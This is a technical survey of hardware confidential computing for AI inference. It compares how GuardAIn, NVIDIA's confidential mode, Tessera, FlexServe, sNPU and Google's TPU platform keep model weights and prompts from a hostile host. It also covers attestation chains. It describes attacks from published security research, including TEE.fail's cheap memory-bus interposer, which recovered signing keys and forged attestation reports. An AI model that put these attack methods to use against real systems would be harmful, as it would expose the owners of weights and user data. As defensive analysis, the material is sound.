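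A malicious model provider could write a program that copies the user's prompt into the output, hoping to retrieve it later. GuardAIn encrypts the output with the data provider's key, so only the user can read the copied prompt. This encryption doesn't protect against indirect signals. For example, a program could vary its running time according to the prompt, but that is a side channel, which the threat model excludes.

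A data provider can also learn about the weights through ordinary requests, without help from the host. In the matrix example, it could submit the identity matrix as M1. The product would then be M2 itself, so the data provider would receive all the weights.

Language models are much harder to copy this way because they apply many layers and normally return only the final result. Dhar and colleagues exclude theft through queries from their threat model, but suggest that the model provider could add programs that add noise or refuse requests beyond a set limit. Task attestation would prevent the host from removing those programs from the queue.

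Serving several users at once would create a more serious problem. A malicious model provider could collude with one user and write a program that copied another user's prompt into the accomplice's output. The NPU would encrypt that output with the accomplice's key, and the program would pass task attestation because it came from the model provider.

Dhar and colleagues suggest marking each page of NPU memory with its owner and tracking how data moves between users during a computation. The NPU could then withhold a result containing another user's data. GuardAIn does not implement this and avoids the problem by not sharing an NPU between users.

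## Removing the host's access before decryption

The host must lose access to a memory region before plaintext appears there, so that it never has a chance to read the plaintext. In GuardAIn, the host delivers ciphertext to a region, and the NPU removes the host's mappings to that region before decryption. NVIDIA's confidential mode puts plaintext in a region that was closed to the host from the start. Tessera decrypts weights as they move into a small on-chip memory, so they never appear as plaintext in main memory.

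In the earlier notation, revoking the host's access ends *H*(*r*) before *P*(*r*) begins. Permanently closing a region to the host keeps *H*(*r*) empty, and on-chip decryption keeps *P*(*r*) empty for off-chip regions that hold weights.

### GuardAIn's sequence

The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into NPU memory, then sends the command to execute the model. Normally this command starts the computation. Dhar and colleagues changed the NPU's firmware so that it first starts a fixed sequence:

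1. The task scheduler tells the memory manager to remove the host's mappings to the model, the data and the workspace. This message passes through memory that the host cannot reach.
2. After the memory manager confirms the removal, the NPU checks the tasks and operator binaries (task attestation).
3. The AI CPUs verify the weights and the prompt and decrypt them in place.
4. The NPU runs the model and writes the answer to a region that the host cannot reach.
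5. The AI CPUs encrypt the answer with the data provider's key.
6. The NPU overwrites the prompt with zeros.
7. The memory manager restores the host's mappings to the input and output regions, and the host collects the encrypted answer.

The paper also gives a different order, in which the host collects the answer before the NPU clears the prompt. Both orders are safe if the prompt and the answer are on separate pages of memory. If they shared a page, giving the host access to the answer would also expose the prompt.

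### Interrupts, failures and requests to remap

A hostile host could interrupt the NPU between locking and decryption to try to make the NPU decrypt the model while the host's mappings are still in place. The attack fails because the task scheduler does not start the decryption program until the memory manager has confirmed that the host has lost access. If the interrupt stops the confirmation from arriving, the memory still holds only ciphertext.

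Dhar and colleagues call this sequence atomic, which usually means that nothing can interrupt it. Here the host can interrupt the sequence but cannot make the NPU skip a step. If the memory manager fails to remove a mapping, the NPU aborts the run. The user then gets no answer, but the threat model excludes denial of service.

The host could also interrupt the NPU after the computation to make it unlock the answer before encrypting it. To prevent this, the task scheduler waits to unlock the answer until the completion queue shows that the encryption program has succeeded. This works only if the host cannot write to that queue, which the host's runtime normally reads to track progress. Dhar and colleagues state that locking cuts the host off from NPU memory and the task queue, but they do not discuss the completion queue separately.

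The host cannot request its mappings back. It communicates with the task scheduler only through tasks, and the only task that affects the mappings is the command to execute the model, which removes them. The NPU restores the host's access to the output only after encrypting it. If the host ends the session, the NPU erases the model and the input before remapping their memory.

### Gaps in GuardAIn's security argument

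Dhar and colleagues' diagram of the 910A shows a translation cache beside the PCIe module, but they never mention clearing it after removing the host's mappings. If an old translation remained there, the host might still reach M2 after decryption.

The system may still perform the step that the description omits. Linux's standard functions for removing DMA mappings also clear cached translations, although one setting lets them postpone this to save time. On the 910A, these functions run on the card, so whether they clear the translations immediately depends on how Huawei configured the firmware.

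Transfers already under way pose a similar problem. A read that finished before decryption would return only ciphertext, but a delayed write could change data after the NPU had checked its tag. The NPU should therefore wait for all earlier transfers to finish before checking the tag. Dhar and colleagues don't describe such a wait.

A third gap is that the paper describes erasing the model when a session ends normally, but not when the NPU resets. Memory can keep its contents through a reset if the power stays on, so the NPU would have to erase the old plaintext before giving the host any new mappings.

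The paper's informal security analysis considers a malicious host, model provider and data provider, and explains why particular attacks should fail. The experiments measured speed and confirmed that the model's answers did not change, but the paper reports no attempt to read locked memory. The conference's reviewers noted that the code would not be public, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Outsiders also cannot check the source code to see whether the firmware clears cached translations.

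### The cost of locking

Removing or restoring the mapping of one 4 KB page takes 2.47 microseconds. Larger batches take slightly less time per page, with 281 pages (1,124 KB) taking about 485 microseconds. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 14 GB, or 3.4 million pages. This is why Dhar and colleagues needed about 7 seconds for Llama 2 7B.

With 1 GB pages, each change takes about 15 microseconds, so 14 pages would take about 0.2 milliseconds. But large pages make it harder to keep secrets apart. The 910A has room for only 32, and if an 8 KB prompt shared a page with the weights, the NPU would expose the weights whenever it unlocked the prompt's region. A design could use large pages for the model and small ones for inputs and outputs, although the paper does not specify this layout.

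After setup, the NPU has to lock and unlock only the input and output regions. The output is larger, since one set of Llama 3's scores takes up about 256 KB. In the tests, changing the mappings for 244 KB took 106 microseconds, so locking and unlocking the output would take roughly 0.2 milliseconds in total. If the NPU returned the scores after every token, it would spend this time on each one.

The table shows how much GuardAIn increased the total inference time. The Llama model is ChatQA-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

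| Model | Input tokens | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 50 | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 500 | 5.34% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 2,000 | 0.91% |
| Llama 3 ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 0.052% |
| Llama 3 ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | 2,048 | 0.028% |
| Llama 3 ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | 6,114 | 0.010% |

The percentage falls because encryption time grows in proportion to the input, while the model's computation time grows faster. A larger model also spends much longer computing on the same input. The AI CPUs can also decrypt the next input while the AI Cores process the current one. These tests handled one request at a time, and Dhar and colleagues report slightly higher overhead for larger batches.

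Setup adds proportionally more time. For GPT-Neo, locking, attestation and decryption together took about 0.17 seconds, which lengthened loading by 50% to 71%. A service that keeps the model loaded incurs this delay only once.

The results cover a single card. Models that don't fit on one card need several, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt the data that passes between the cards. The link between 910A cards carries 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) per second, about ten times the AI CPUs' fastest encryption rate. Dhar and colleagues conclude that splitting a model across cards would require dedicated encryption hardware.

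### NVIDIA's permanently closed region

NVIDIA's H100 avoids repeated locking by dividing the GPU's memory into an unprotected part and a compute protected region, which holds the plaintext. The GPU enters confidential mode only after a reset, so it blocks the host's access to the protected region before any secret arrives. The host cannot regain access by changing the mode setting during a session, because the change takes effect only at the next reset, which wipes the memory.

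A firewall on the PCIe connection restricts the BAR windows, and a second firewall blocks other GPUs that connect over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how data enters and leaves the protected region through copy engines, which are circuits with built-in encryption hardware. To bring M2 in, a copy engine fetches the ciphertext from unprotected memory, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it, and writes the plaintext to the protected region. It encrypts data that leaves the region.

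The GPU also restricts the compute engines that run the model. Once one of them has accessed the protected region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside that region causes a fault. A faulty or malicious program therefore cannot write M2 directly into memory that the host can read. It could still copy weights into an answer inside the protected region, and a copy engine would then encrypt that answer and send it to the user.

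Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys. Ordinary programs and the driver each use one key for incoming data and another for outgoing data. Each channel also has a counter that advances after every transfer, so the tag check fails if the host replays an old message.

When software frees protected memory, the driver in the confidential VM sends the GPU signed commands to erase it. The signature lets the GPU detect any change the host makes to these commands.

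### Which registers stay visible

The firewall leaves some control registers open so that the host can manage the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of what each register does, so Gu and colleagues measured how many remained visible. Their program read the entire 16 MB BAR0 window of an H100 four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on, making 4,194,304 reads in each pass.

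| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Confidential mode cut the positions that returned a non-zero value from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This large reduction is only weak evidence about the remaining risk, since a single register could matter if it revealed a secret or controlled a protection. Gu and colleagues could not determine what all of the exposed registers do, and they ask NVIDIA to explain why each must stay accessible.

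A zero is also ambiguous, because the firewall may be hiding a register, there may be no register at that position, or a visible register may contain zero. The scan tested only reads, so it does not show whether the host could write to any of these positions.

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the B200, from the generation after the H100. They work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field with an interest in showing a small slowdown, but their method was careful. They ran the same models on the same machine with and without protection, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the use of a confidential VM. The study measured speed and did not test whether the protection works.

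With well-configured software, confidential inference was about 1% to 3% slower. A 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Some unmodified software ran 30% to 40% slower.

Much of this difference comes from how often the host gives the GPU new work. Confidential mode encrypts the host's commands, which adds about 12 microseconds to each program launch. Asad and Grunseid built a simplified test that launched about 181 programs for each generated token. Confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the host sent every launch separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them all as one prepared graph.

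Moving data to the GPU is also slower. The B200 received encrypted data at about 10 GB per second, and more processor threads did not help because the software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single processor core. At that rate, transferring Llama 3 8B would take about 1.7 seconds. Once the data is in GPU memory, the arithmetic runs at full speed.

Confidential mode on the B200 also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which GuardAIn does not support. Training, which depends heavily on this traffic, ran 10% to 13% slower on eight GPUs. These figures are not directly comparable with GuardAIn's because the models, workloads and number of processors differ, and NVIDIA's figures also include the overhead of the confidential VM.

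### Tessera's decryption inside the chip

Tessera is a design for chips on which the NPU and the main processor share memory. The weights stay encrypted in that memory, and a circuit between it and the NPU decrypts each 64-byte block as the NPU fetches it. The plaintext goes into SRAM, a small, fast memory inside the chip, which holds only the part of the model currently in use.

The circuit uses AES in counter mode. For a block at physical address *a*, Naskar defines the counter as

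*counter*(*a*) = *N* ‖ ⌊*a* / 64⌋

where *N* is a number specific to the model and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The circuit knows the address before the data arrives, so it can prepare the random-looking bits during the wait and then combine them with the ciphertext in one or two clock cycles.

The counter has to change from block to block. If two blocks used the same random-looking bits, XORing their ciphertexts would cancel those bits and leave *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂. Model weights often contain long runs of zeros, and if *P*₁ were all zeros, the result would be *P*₂.

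The formula in Naskar's description gives only one counter for each 64-byte block, but AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so each block needs four different counters. The developer encrypts the weights before the device's operating system has decided where to put them, so either the weights must always load at the same physical addresses, or a trusted component must re-encrypt them on the device.

The SRAM also needs its own protection. Naskar relies on the chip's SMMU to block the main processor, but an SMMU does not normally check the main processor's requests, so a working chip would probably need another filter on the processor's path to the SRAM. Tessera depends on trusted firmware to configure these protections correctly.

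The design protects only the weights. Naskar does not explain how the NPU would protect prompts, intermediate results or answers in shared memory. Tessera also lacks authentication tags for detecting altered weights, which Naskar describes as the most urgent gap to close.

#### Clearing the memory on an interruption

An operating system may interrupt one NPU task to run another, which could then read weights left in the SRAM. Tessera prevents this with a hardware procedure that the operating system cannot skip or delay. The NPU stops requesting data, waits for transfers in progress to finish, overwrites the SRAM with zeros and deletes the decryption key. The next task can start only after these steps are complete. When the first task resumes, the decryption circuit receives the key again and the NPU fetches the weights it needs from shared memory.

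Naskar estimates the time needed to clear the SRAM as

*T* = *S* / *B* + 1.5 microseconds

where *S* is the size of the SRAM and *B* is the speed at which the chip can overwrite it. The estimates range from 5.4 to 9.8 microseconds for three existing chips, compared with at least 100 microseconds for an ordinary switch between tasks. They do not include the time to fetch the weights again or repeat unfinished work.

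#### Projected speed

Nobody has built a Tessera chip, so Naskar projected its speed from software encryption and memory delays measured on three computers. Preparing the bits for a 64-byte block took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, while fetching a block from memory took 38.7 to 71.6, so the encryption work should finish before the data arrives. Naskar projects that Tessera would retain 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed.

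The projected circuit handles 22.4 GB per second, while an H100's memory is about 150 times as fast. Naskar estimates that the circuit would occupy 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts. Multiplying both figures by 150 gives about 6 square millimetres and 13 watts, which seems feasible for a data-centre chip. This rough calculation leaves out the hardware needed to detect tampering, which could take up more space and slow memory access.

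### FlexServe on phone-class chips

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses revocation on a chip where the NPU shares memory with the main processor. It protects a model from a compromised operating system, but it trusts a small monitor and a secure part of the main processor. Both are part of the host, so FlexServe assumes a weaker attacker than GuardAIn does.

The monitor controls a second translation table beneath the operating system's own. A program's memory request must pass through both tables. When the secure part needs memory, the operating system chooses some free pages and the monitor removes them from the second table. The operating system can still request the pages back, but it cannot read them. The monitor also removes the pages from other devices' SMMU tables so that those devices cannot reach them by DMA.

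The NPU switches between ordinary and protected use. For protected use, the monitor hides the NPU's control registers from the operating system and lets the NPU access only protected pages. A task therefore cannot copy weights into ordinary memory. Wu and colleagues measured 0.21 milliseconds for each switch.

When the operating system needs memory back, FlexServe overwrites pages of weights with zeros. It encrypts any key-value cache and saves it to storage before clearing those pages. To save time, it can allocate pages to the operating system before it has finished clearing them. If a program tries to use one of these pages before it is cleared, the processor makes the program wait.

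Wu and colleagues built a prototype on a small board with 16 GB of memory. Text generation was 3.01% slower on average than in an unprotected system. The second translation table also slowed ordinary programs by 2.46% while it was active.

To avoid that overhead when nobody is using the model, FlexServe can turn the second table off. It later checks a fingerprint of the monitor to detect any changes by the operating system, but this check does not hide data. FlexServe can keep weights and conversations in protected pages between requests, and Wu and colleagues do not describe clearing those pages before turning the protection off. Any plaintext left there would become readable.

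FlexServe cannot protect a prompt typed into an ordinary app on a compromised phone, because the operating system can read the prompt before FlexServe receives it. The weights would remain protected.

### sNPU and sharing the chip's internal memory

FlexServe gives the whole NPU to either protected or ordinary work. In *sNPU*, Feng, Feng and colleagues designed an NPU that can do both at once. Plaintext inside such an NPU needs protection from other tasks as well as from the operating system.

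Before a protected task starts in sNPU, a trusted monitor on the main processor reserves secure memory and sets registers inside the NPU that specify which addresses the task may use. The NPU checks each large transfer once, whereas an IOMMU checks every small packet in it. In the tests, sNPU needed about 5% as many address translations as an IOMMU.

Each line of the NPU's internal memory also has a label, either secure or ordinary. In memory that belongs to one core, the core cannot read a line whose label differs from its own, but it can overwrite the line, which replaces the data and the label. In memory that several cores share, an ordinary core can neither read nor write a secure line. These rules stop an ordinary task from reading weights that a protected task has left behind.

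Labels make it unnecessary to clear the memory at every switch. Feng and colleagues found that saving, clearing and restoring it after each small block of work slowed models by about 25%. This suggests that frequent interruptions could add more overhead to Tessera than Naskar estimated for clearing alone.

In a prototype on reprogrammable hardware, sNPU caused no measurable slowdown and needed about 1% more on-chip memory. An IOMMU slowed the same models by 10% to 20%, depending on how many translations it could cache. The tests excluded decryption time and used models much smaller than those behind current chatbots.

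### Comparing the barriers

| Design | What enforces the barrier | When it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAIn | The NPU's firmware and SMMU | After the ciphertext arrives and before decryption | From 16.03% for a small model to 0.01% for a larger one |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Firewalls and copy engines in the GPU, with a confidential VM | When the GPU starts in confidential mode | About 1% to 3% with well-configured software |
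| Tessera | A decryption circuit and a barrier around the on-chip memory | Before the first weights reach the chip | 1.6% of memory speed, projected |
| FlexServe | A monitor on the main processor and the chip's SMMUs | When the monitor takes a page from the operating system | 3.01% slower text generation |
| sNPU | Registers and labels in the NPU, set by a monitor on the main processor | Before a protected task starts | No measured slowdown, excluding decryption |

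Speed is a weak reason to choose one of these barriers over another, because most of the reported slowdowns are small and the tests differ. The barriers differ more in how well they work when the whole host is hostile. FlexServe and sNPU fail if the attacker controls their monitors, and Tessera depends on trusted firmware on the shared chip. NVIDIA's GPU can block the host by itself, but the confidential VM that supplies its data and commands runs on the host's processor.

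Only GuardAIn enforces its barrier without a trusted component on the host, but this requires its firmware to close and reopen the input and output regions correctly for every request. A permanently closed region would not need this switching, and a future NPU could use one without a confidential VM.

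## What must still be trusted in the device and the machine

GuardAIn keeps the host out of M2 only if the card's firmware removes the mappings. The cloud provider owns both the card and the server, and could try to install firmware that reports the memory as locked but leaves it open. The model provider and the data provider therefore need evidence about the card before they send it anything secret, and that evidence has to pass through the host they distrust.

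### From a fused key to a decryption key

The evidence starts with a hardware root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend. In GuardAIn, this is a secret key that the manufacturer burns into the chip's e-fuses, tiny switches that change only once. Software cannot read the key out of the chip. Dhar and colleagues build the rest of the protection on it:

1. When the card starts, the control processor checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. It rejects an unsigned image.
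2. The card measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes.
3. The hardware security module uses the root key and the measurement to derive new keys for the session.
4. The model provider and the data provider each perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the NPU. In such an exchange, two parties agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read. The host passes the messages along but cannot work out the key.
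5. During the exchange, the NPU sends a signed statement of its firmware version. The providers stop if it is not the version they expect.
6. The model provider encrypts the weights with its key, and the data provider encrypts the prompt with its own.

GuardAIn needs both secure boot, which rejects unsigned code, and measured boot, which records a fingerprint of the code. An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the cloud provider could install it without breaking secure boot. The fingerprint lets the other parties notice the old version.

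When a device loads several pieces of firmware, measured boot can combine them into one value. Starting from *m*₀ = 0, the device computes

*mᵢ* = hash(*mᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *Fᵢ*)

for each piece *Fᵢ*. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. Each piece has to measure the next one before running it, because altered code that ran first could fake its own measurement.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a similar chain for its Blackwell GPUs. The GPU signs a report with a private key fused into it at the factory. NVIDIA's attestation service compares this report and a second one from the host's processor with known-good values. If both match, the model provider can release the model's decryption key to the confidential VM.

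For large models, releasing a key is more practical than GuardAIn's arrangement. GuardAIn derives new keys for every session and encrypts the weights with one of them, so the model provider has to encrypt and send all 17.4 GB of Llama 3 8B each time. With key release, the provider encrypts the weights once, the cloud stores the ciphertext, and only a short key has to be sent after each successful check. GuardAIn could do the same by encrypting the model's long-term key with the session key.

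Customers must trust whoever runs the service that releases the key. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, warns that customers often use the cloud provider's key management service. A hostile cloud provider could then release the key to itself. Supplying your own key doesn't help if the cloud provider's service still handles it. An independent service removes this problem, but the model then depends on two companies' systems and the link between them.

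### What an attestation report can prove

A valid report shows that a chip with a genuine manufacturer's key started with particular firmware, but does not by itself show that the user is talking to that chip. ANSSI points out that a host could capture a report from a protected machine and present it while running the work somewhere else.

The usual remedy is to include a public key for the connection in the signed report. The user encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and that private key never leaves the protected device. A host that presented another device's report could not decrypt the prompt. GuardAIn's key exchange gives the same protection, provided that users can tell the NPU's public key from an impostor's.

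Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has a public key infrastructure, a system for certifying whose key is whose, to authenticate the exchange. But the cloud provider is the attacker. If it could decide which keys counted as genuine, it could sit between the user and the NPU, complete a separate exchange with each, and read everything they sent each other. To prevent this, the certificates would have to lead back to the chip's manufacturer. Dhar and colleagues may have meant this, since they call the fused key an unforgeable identity.

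The data provider's browser must also be trusted, because it handles the plaintext prompt when it turns it into tokens and encrypts them. If the cloud provider also serves the web page, it could send one user a page that copies the prompt before encrypting it, and the NPU's attestation would still be valid. An app from an independent publisher would be harder to alter for a single user.

Attestation also covers only the device's state when it was checked, which NVIDIA says typically happens once, at startup. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that hardware prevents anyone from changing the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. A flaw in the running code could still give an attacker control. GuardAIn added only about 2,000 lines of code to Huawei's software, but the trusted firmware also includes a small Linux kernel, a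 memory manager and a task scheduler. A flaw in any of them might reopen the locked memory.

The table applies these limits to things a hostile cloud provider might try.

| Attempt by the cloud provider | What happens |
|---|---|
| Installs unsigned firmware | Secure boot rejects it |
| Installs an old, signed version with a known flaw | The providers can detect it if they check the version |
| Imitates an NPU in software | The imitation has no fused key and cannot produce a valid report |
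| Borrows a report from another machine | The attempt fails if the report contains a key for the connection |
| Exploits a firmware flaw after startup | The report stays valid |
| Extracts the signing key from a genuine chip | False reports look genuine |
| Attaches a probe to a memory bus | The report stays valid |

Attestation cannot be used to check the manufacturer, because anyone with a copy of the fused keys could produce valid reports for a machine with no protection. ANSSI treats the manufacturer and its suppliers, along with anyone powerful enough to coerce them, as a separate class of attacker. It notes that confidential computing does not claim to stop this class, which is a serious exclusion for a model that needs protection from states.

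### Why debugging has to be off

GuardAIn blocks debugging commands that print the contents of M2, because even genuine, correctly signed firmware would leak those contents if it executed such a command.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables JTAG, a standard electrical port for testing and debugging chips, and lets the server's management controller read only basic information about the card's health. It also turns off performance counters, which count certain events inside the GPU, because they could reveal something about the data.

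Developers need performance counters to make their programs faster, so NVIDIA offers a separate development mode that keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers but turns the counters back on. A customer must therefore check the GPU's mode, as well as that the GPU is genuine and its encryption works, or they could send secrets to a GPU that the operator is measuring with those counters.

Turning off debugging makes faults harder to fix. If a protected model crashes, the operator cannot inspect the memory and may have to reproduce the fault on an unprotected card with non-sensitive data.

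### The dispute over the host's processor

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with their own protection from designs that extend a protected area on the host's processor to the accelerator. NVIDIA combines the two approaches. Its GPU has its own root of trust and barriers, but the driver that sends it work must run in a confidential VM. Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommend SEV-SNP.

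The best argument for the confidential VM is that a chatbot does more than multiply matrices. Software also has to split the text into tokens, choose each new token from the model's scores, and perhaps search the user's documents, all of which requires plaintext. A confidential VM can do these jobs with ordinary software, and NVIDIA says existing GPU programs should run in it without changes. Without a trusted processor on the host, these jobs have to move to the accelerator or the user's device. GuardAIn moves tokenization to the browser and returns encrypted scores, so something other than the host must also choose the next token.

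Huawei's support for Ascend inference in confidential containers also needs a confidential VM, so the product requires more trust in the host than the prototype built by Huawei's researchers does.

Dhar and colleagues object that a confidential VM enlarges the trusted computing base and ties the customer to particular processors. Two earlier designs, ShEF and Graphcore's, do without one. ShEF uses a reprogrammable chip that accepts only encrypted and authenticated configurations. In Graphcore's, a special compiler in a secure room turns the whole model into an encrypted program, and the host only delivers it. Dhar and colleagues consider both designs impractical for large language models. Graphcore's also requires extensive hardware changes and rules out interactive work in the usual AI frameworks.

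A confidential VM's attestation covers the memory it starts with, and software that loads later needs further checks. ANSSI found that customers could not complete those checks on the public clouds it reviewed. The cloud provider supplied the first firmware to run in the VM, often without letting customers inspect it, and verification usually ended once the operating system had started. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2025) also argues that confidential VMs fall short in public clouds.

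GuardAIn reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since its users can't inspect the NPU's firmware either. Researchers have attacked Intel's and AMD's protections for years and published many flaws. GuardAIn is a prototype that has had far less scrutiny, so a short list of known flaws would be poor evidence that it is safer. It still makes sense to trust fewer components, because a flaw in the host's processor can't expose a secret that the processor never receives.

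### Google's hardened TPU platform

Google takes a third approach for its own services. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on private data from users' devices. Confidential VMs on AMD processors handle the ordinary computing, and the models run on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), in a "hardened TPU platform" with properties Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE".

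The platform's root of trust is Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Only approved software can run on the TPU machines. Nobody can log in to them and type commands, even in an emergency. Google also says that it discards the data when the user's session ends.

The user's device checks the attestation of only the first server it contacts. That server and the ones behind it check one another until the request reaches a TPU. An internal Google service compares each machine's measurements with Google's own reference values and issues credentials to those that pass. The user must therefore trust Google to decide which TPU machines are safe. To make a secret change harder, Google publishes fingerprints of the application software in a public ledger, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

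A typical TEE is meant to protect data even when the machine's operating system is hostile. In describing the TPU platform, Google puts more emphasis on ensuring that the operating system is the approved one and that no employee can get in. This protection is useful against a curious or malicious employee but much weaker against Google itself, which designs the chip, approves the software, runs the key service and owns the building.

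A review by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) provides some independent evidence. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the system. The review covered the TPU platform but excluded the AMD-based platform for confidential VMs.

Google also makes it harder for an intruder on one server to find a particular person's prompts. Relays run by other companies hide the user's network address, and an anonymous token replaces the user's identity, although the contents of a prompt can still reveal who wrote it. GuardAIn has no equivalent protections.

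In June 2026, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple's Private Cloud Compute would run partly on the same infrastructure in Google Cloud. Dhar and colleagues had listed Apple's service as relying on Apple's own chips and operating system. Under the new arrangement, Apple still answers to the user but no longer owns all the machines, which is closer to the situation GuardAIn was designed for.

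| Design | Trusted in the accelerator | Trusted on the host | Companies the user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAIn | The NPU, its fused key and its firmware | Nothing | Huawei |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | The GPU, its fused key and its firmware | An Intel or AMD processor, and a confidential VM with its operating system and driver | NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, and whoever supplies the VM's software |
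| Google's Private AI Compute | The TPU platform and its Titan root of trust | An AMD processor, confidential VMs and Google's approved software | Google and AMD |

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed in October 2025 how much can depend on the host's processor. It describes an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, which the researchers used to observe the encrypted data passing between the two. They built it for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

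The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A cloud provider has both.

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If *E*(*a*, *x*) is the ciphertext of value *x* at address *a*, then

*E*(*a*, *x*) = *E*(*a*, *y*) exactly when *x* = *y*

An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when the same value is written to the same address again. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions during a single signing operation to recover the secret key that an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestation reports. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate".

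With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer. This also let them defeat NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The GPU's report showed that a protected GPU existed, and the forged processor report presumably supplied the false link between that GPU and their machine. They then ran two applications without any protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's check.

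AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to prevent attacks that rely on reading it. Chuang and colleagues got around this with an interposer that reads the memory bus directly, and used it to extract signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

TEE.fail requires physical access to only one server, which need not be the one the victim believes is in use. An attacker who extracts a key from that server can make other, unprotected computers look genuine until somebody revokes the key.

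#### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends earlier attacks on DDR4 memory to Intel's newer Xeon processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope.

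Those replies are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's promises. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals, saying, for example, that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and a $1,000 device made with tweezers hardly seems sophisticated. However, the DDR memory belongs to the host's processor, and NVIDIA leaves its protection to Intel and AMD. Customers of the combined system could easily believe they have a protection that Intel and AMD disclaim.

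The flaw remained unfixed in 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Later that year, the DDRop attack also used a board on the DDR5 bus.

Some services have responded by accepting a processor only if it is in a secure data centre or its individual identity is on an approved list. These checks make sense for blockchain networks, where a stranger with a server at home can join by presenting a valid attestation. But they require users to trust the data centre's operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary, so they do not help a user whose attacker is the operator.

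TEE.fail is the best evidence for GuardAIn's decision not to trust the host's processor. In GuardAIn, the host's memory contains only ciphertext, and the processor does not have the keys, so watching the memory bus would reveal neither the weights nor the prompt. A borrowed attestation report would not help either, because only the NPU that took part in the key exchange can decrypt what follows. TEE.fail did not test the 910A itself, however, and a laboratory that extracted the card's fused key could impersonate the card in the same way.

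### Why the H100's memory is unencrypted

GuardAIn bases its claim to withstand physical access on encrypting everything that enters or leaves the NPU. But the card's HBM holds the weights in plaintext, so the claim also depends on how hard that memory is to tap.

NVIDIA makes the same assumption about the H100, that memory inside the package is safe from everyday physical attack tools. Ordinary server memory comes in removable modules, so an attacker can insert an interposer into the socket. The H100's processor and its 80 GB of HBM share a single package, with no socket between them. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine connections without breaking the device, which takes much more skill and equipment than TEE.fail did.

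Speed is another reason to leave HBM unencrypted, because a decryption circuit would have to match the memory's bandwidth, which is increasing. VentureBeat lists about 8 TB per second for each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 system and about 22 TB per second in its successor, Rubin. At Rubin's speed, the circuit that Naskar projected for Tessera would occupy roughly 39 square millimetres and use 88 watts, which a large GPU might still accommodate.

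Memory protection in later chips varies with their packaging. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation and server card, has its video memory outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the two. For the Blackwell GPUs with HBM, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU but do not mention any for the HBM. Rubin extends encryption across a whole rack of GPUs, but encrypting the links between chips does not necessarily encrypt each chip's own memory, so Rubin's HBM may or may not contain plaintext.

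NVIDIA's choice is reasonable against a technician with a cheap probe, but less so against a state that wants the weights of a valuable model, since a state can afford to destroy many GPUs while learning how to open one.

### Protecting a bus that an attacker can reach

An NPU whose memory is outside its package lacks the physical protection of in-package memory, so it has to encrypt the data. It also has to guard against replay attacks such as DDRop by keeping metadata for each block of memory, such as a version number and an authentication code. If the version number is also an input to the encryption, the same value no longer produces the same ciphertext, which would defeat the ciphertext comparisons used in TEE.fail.

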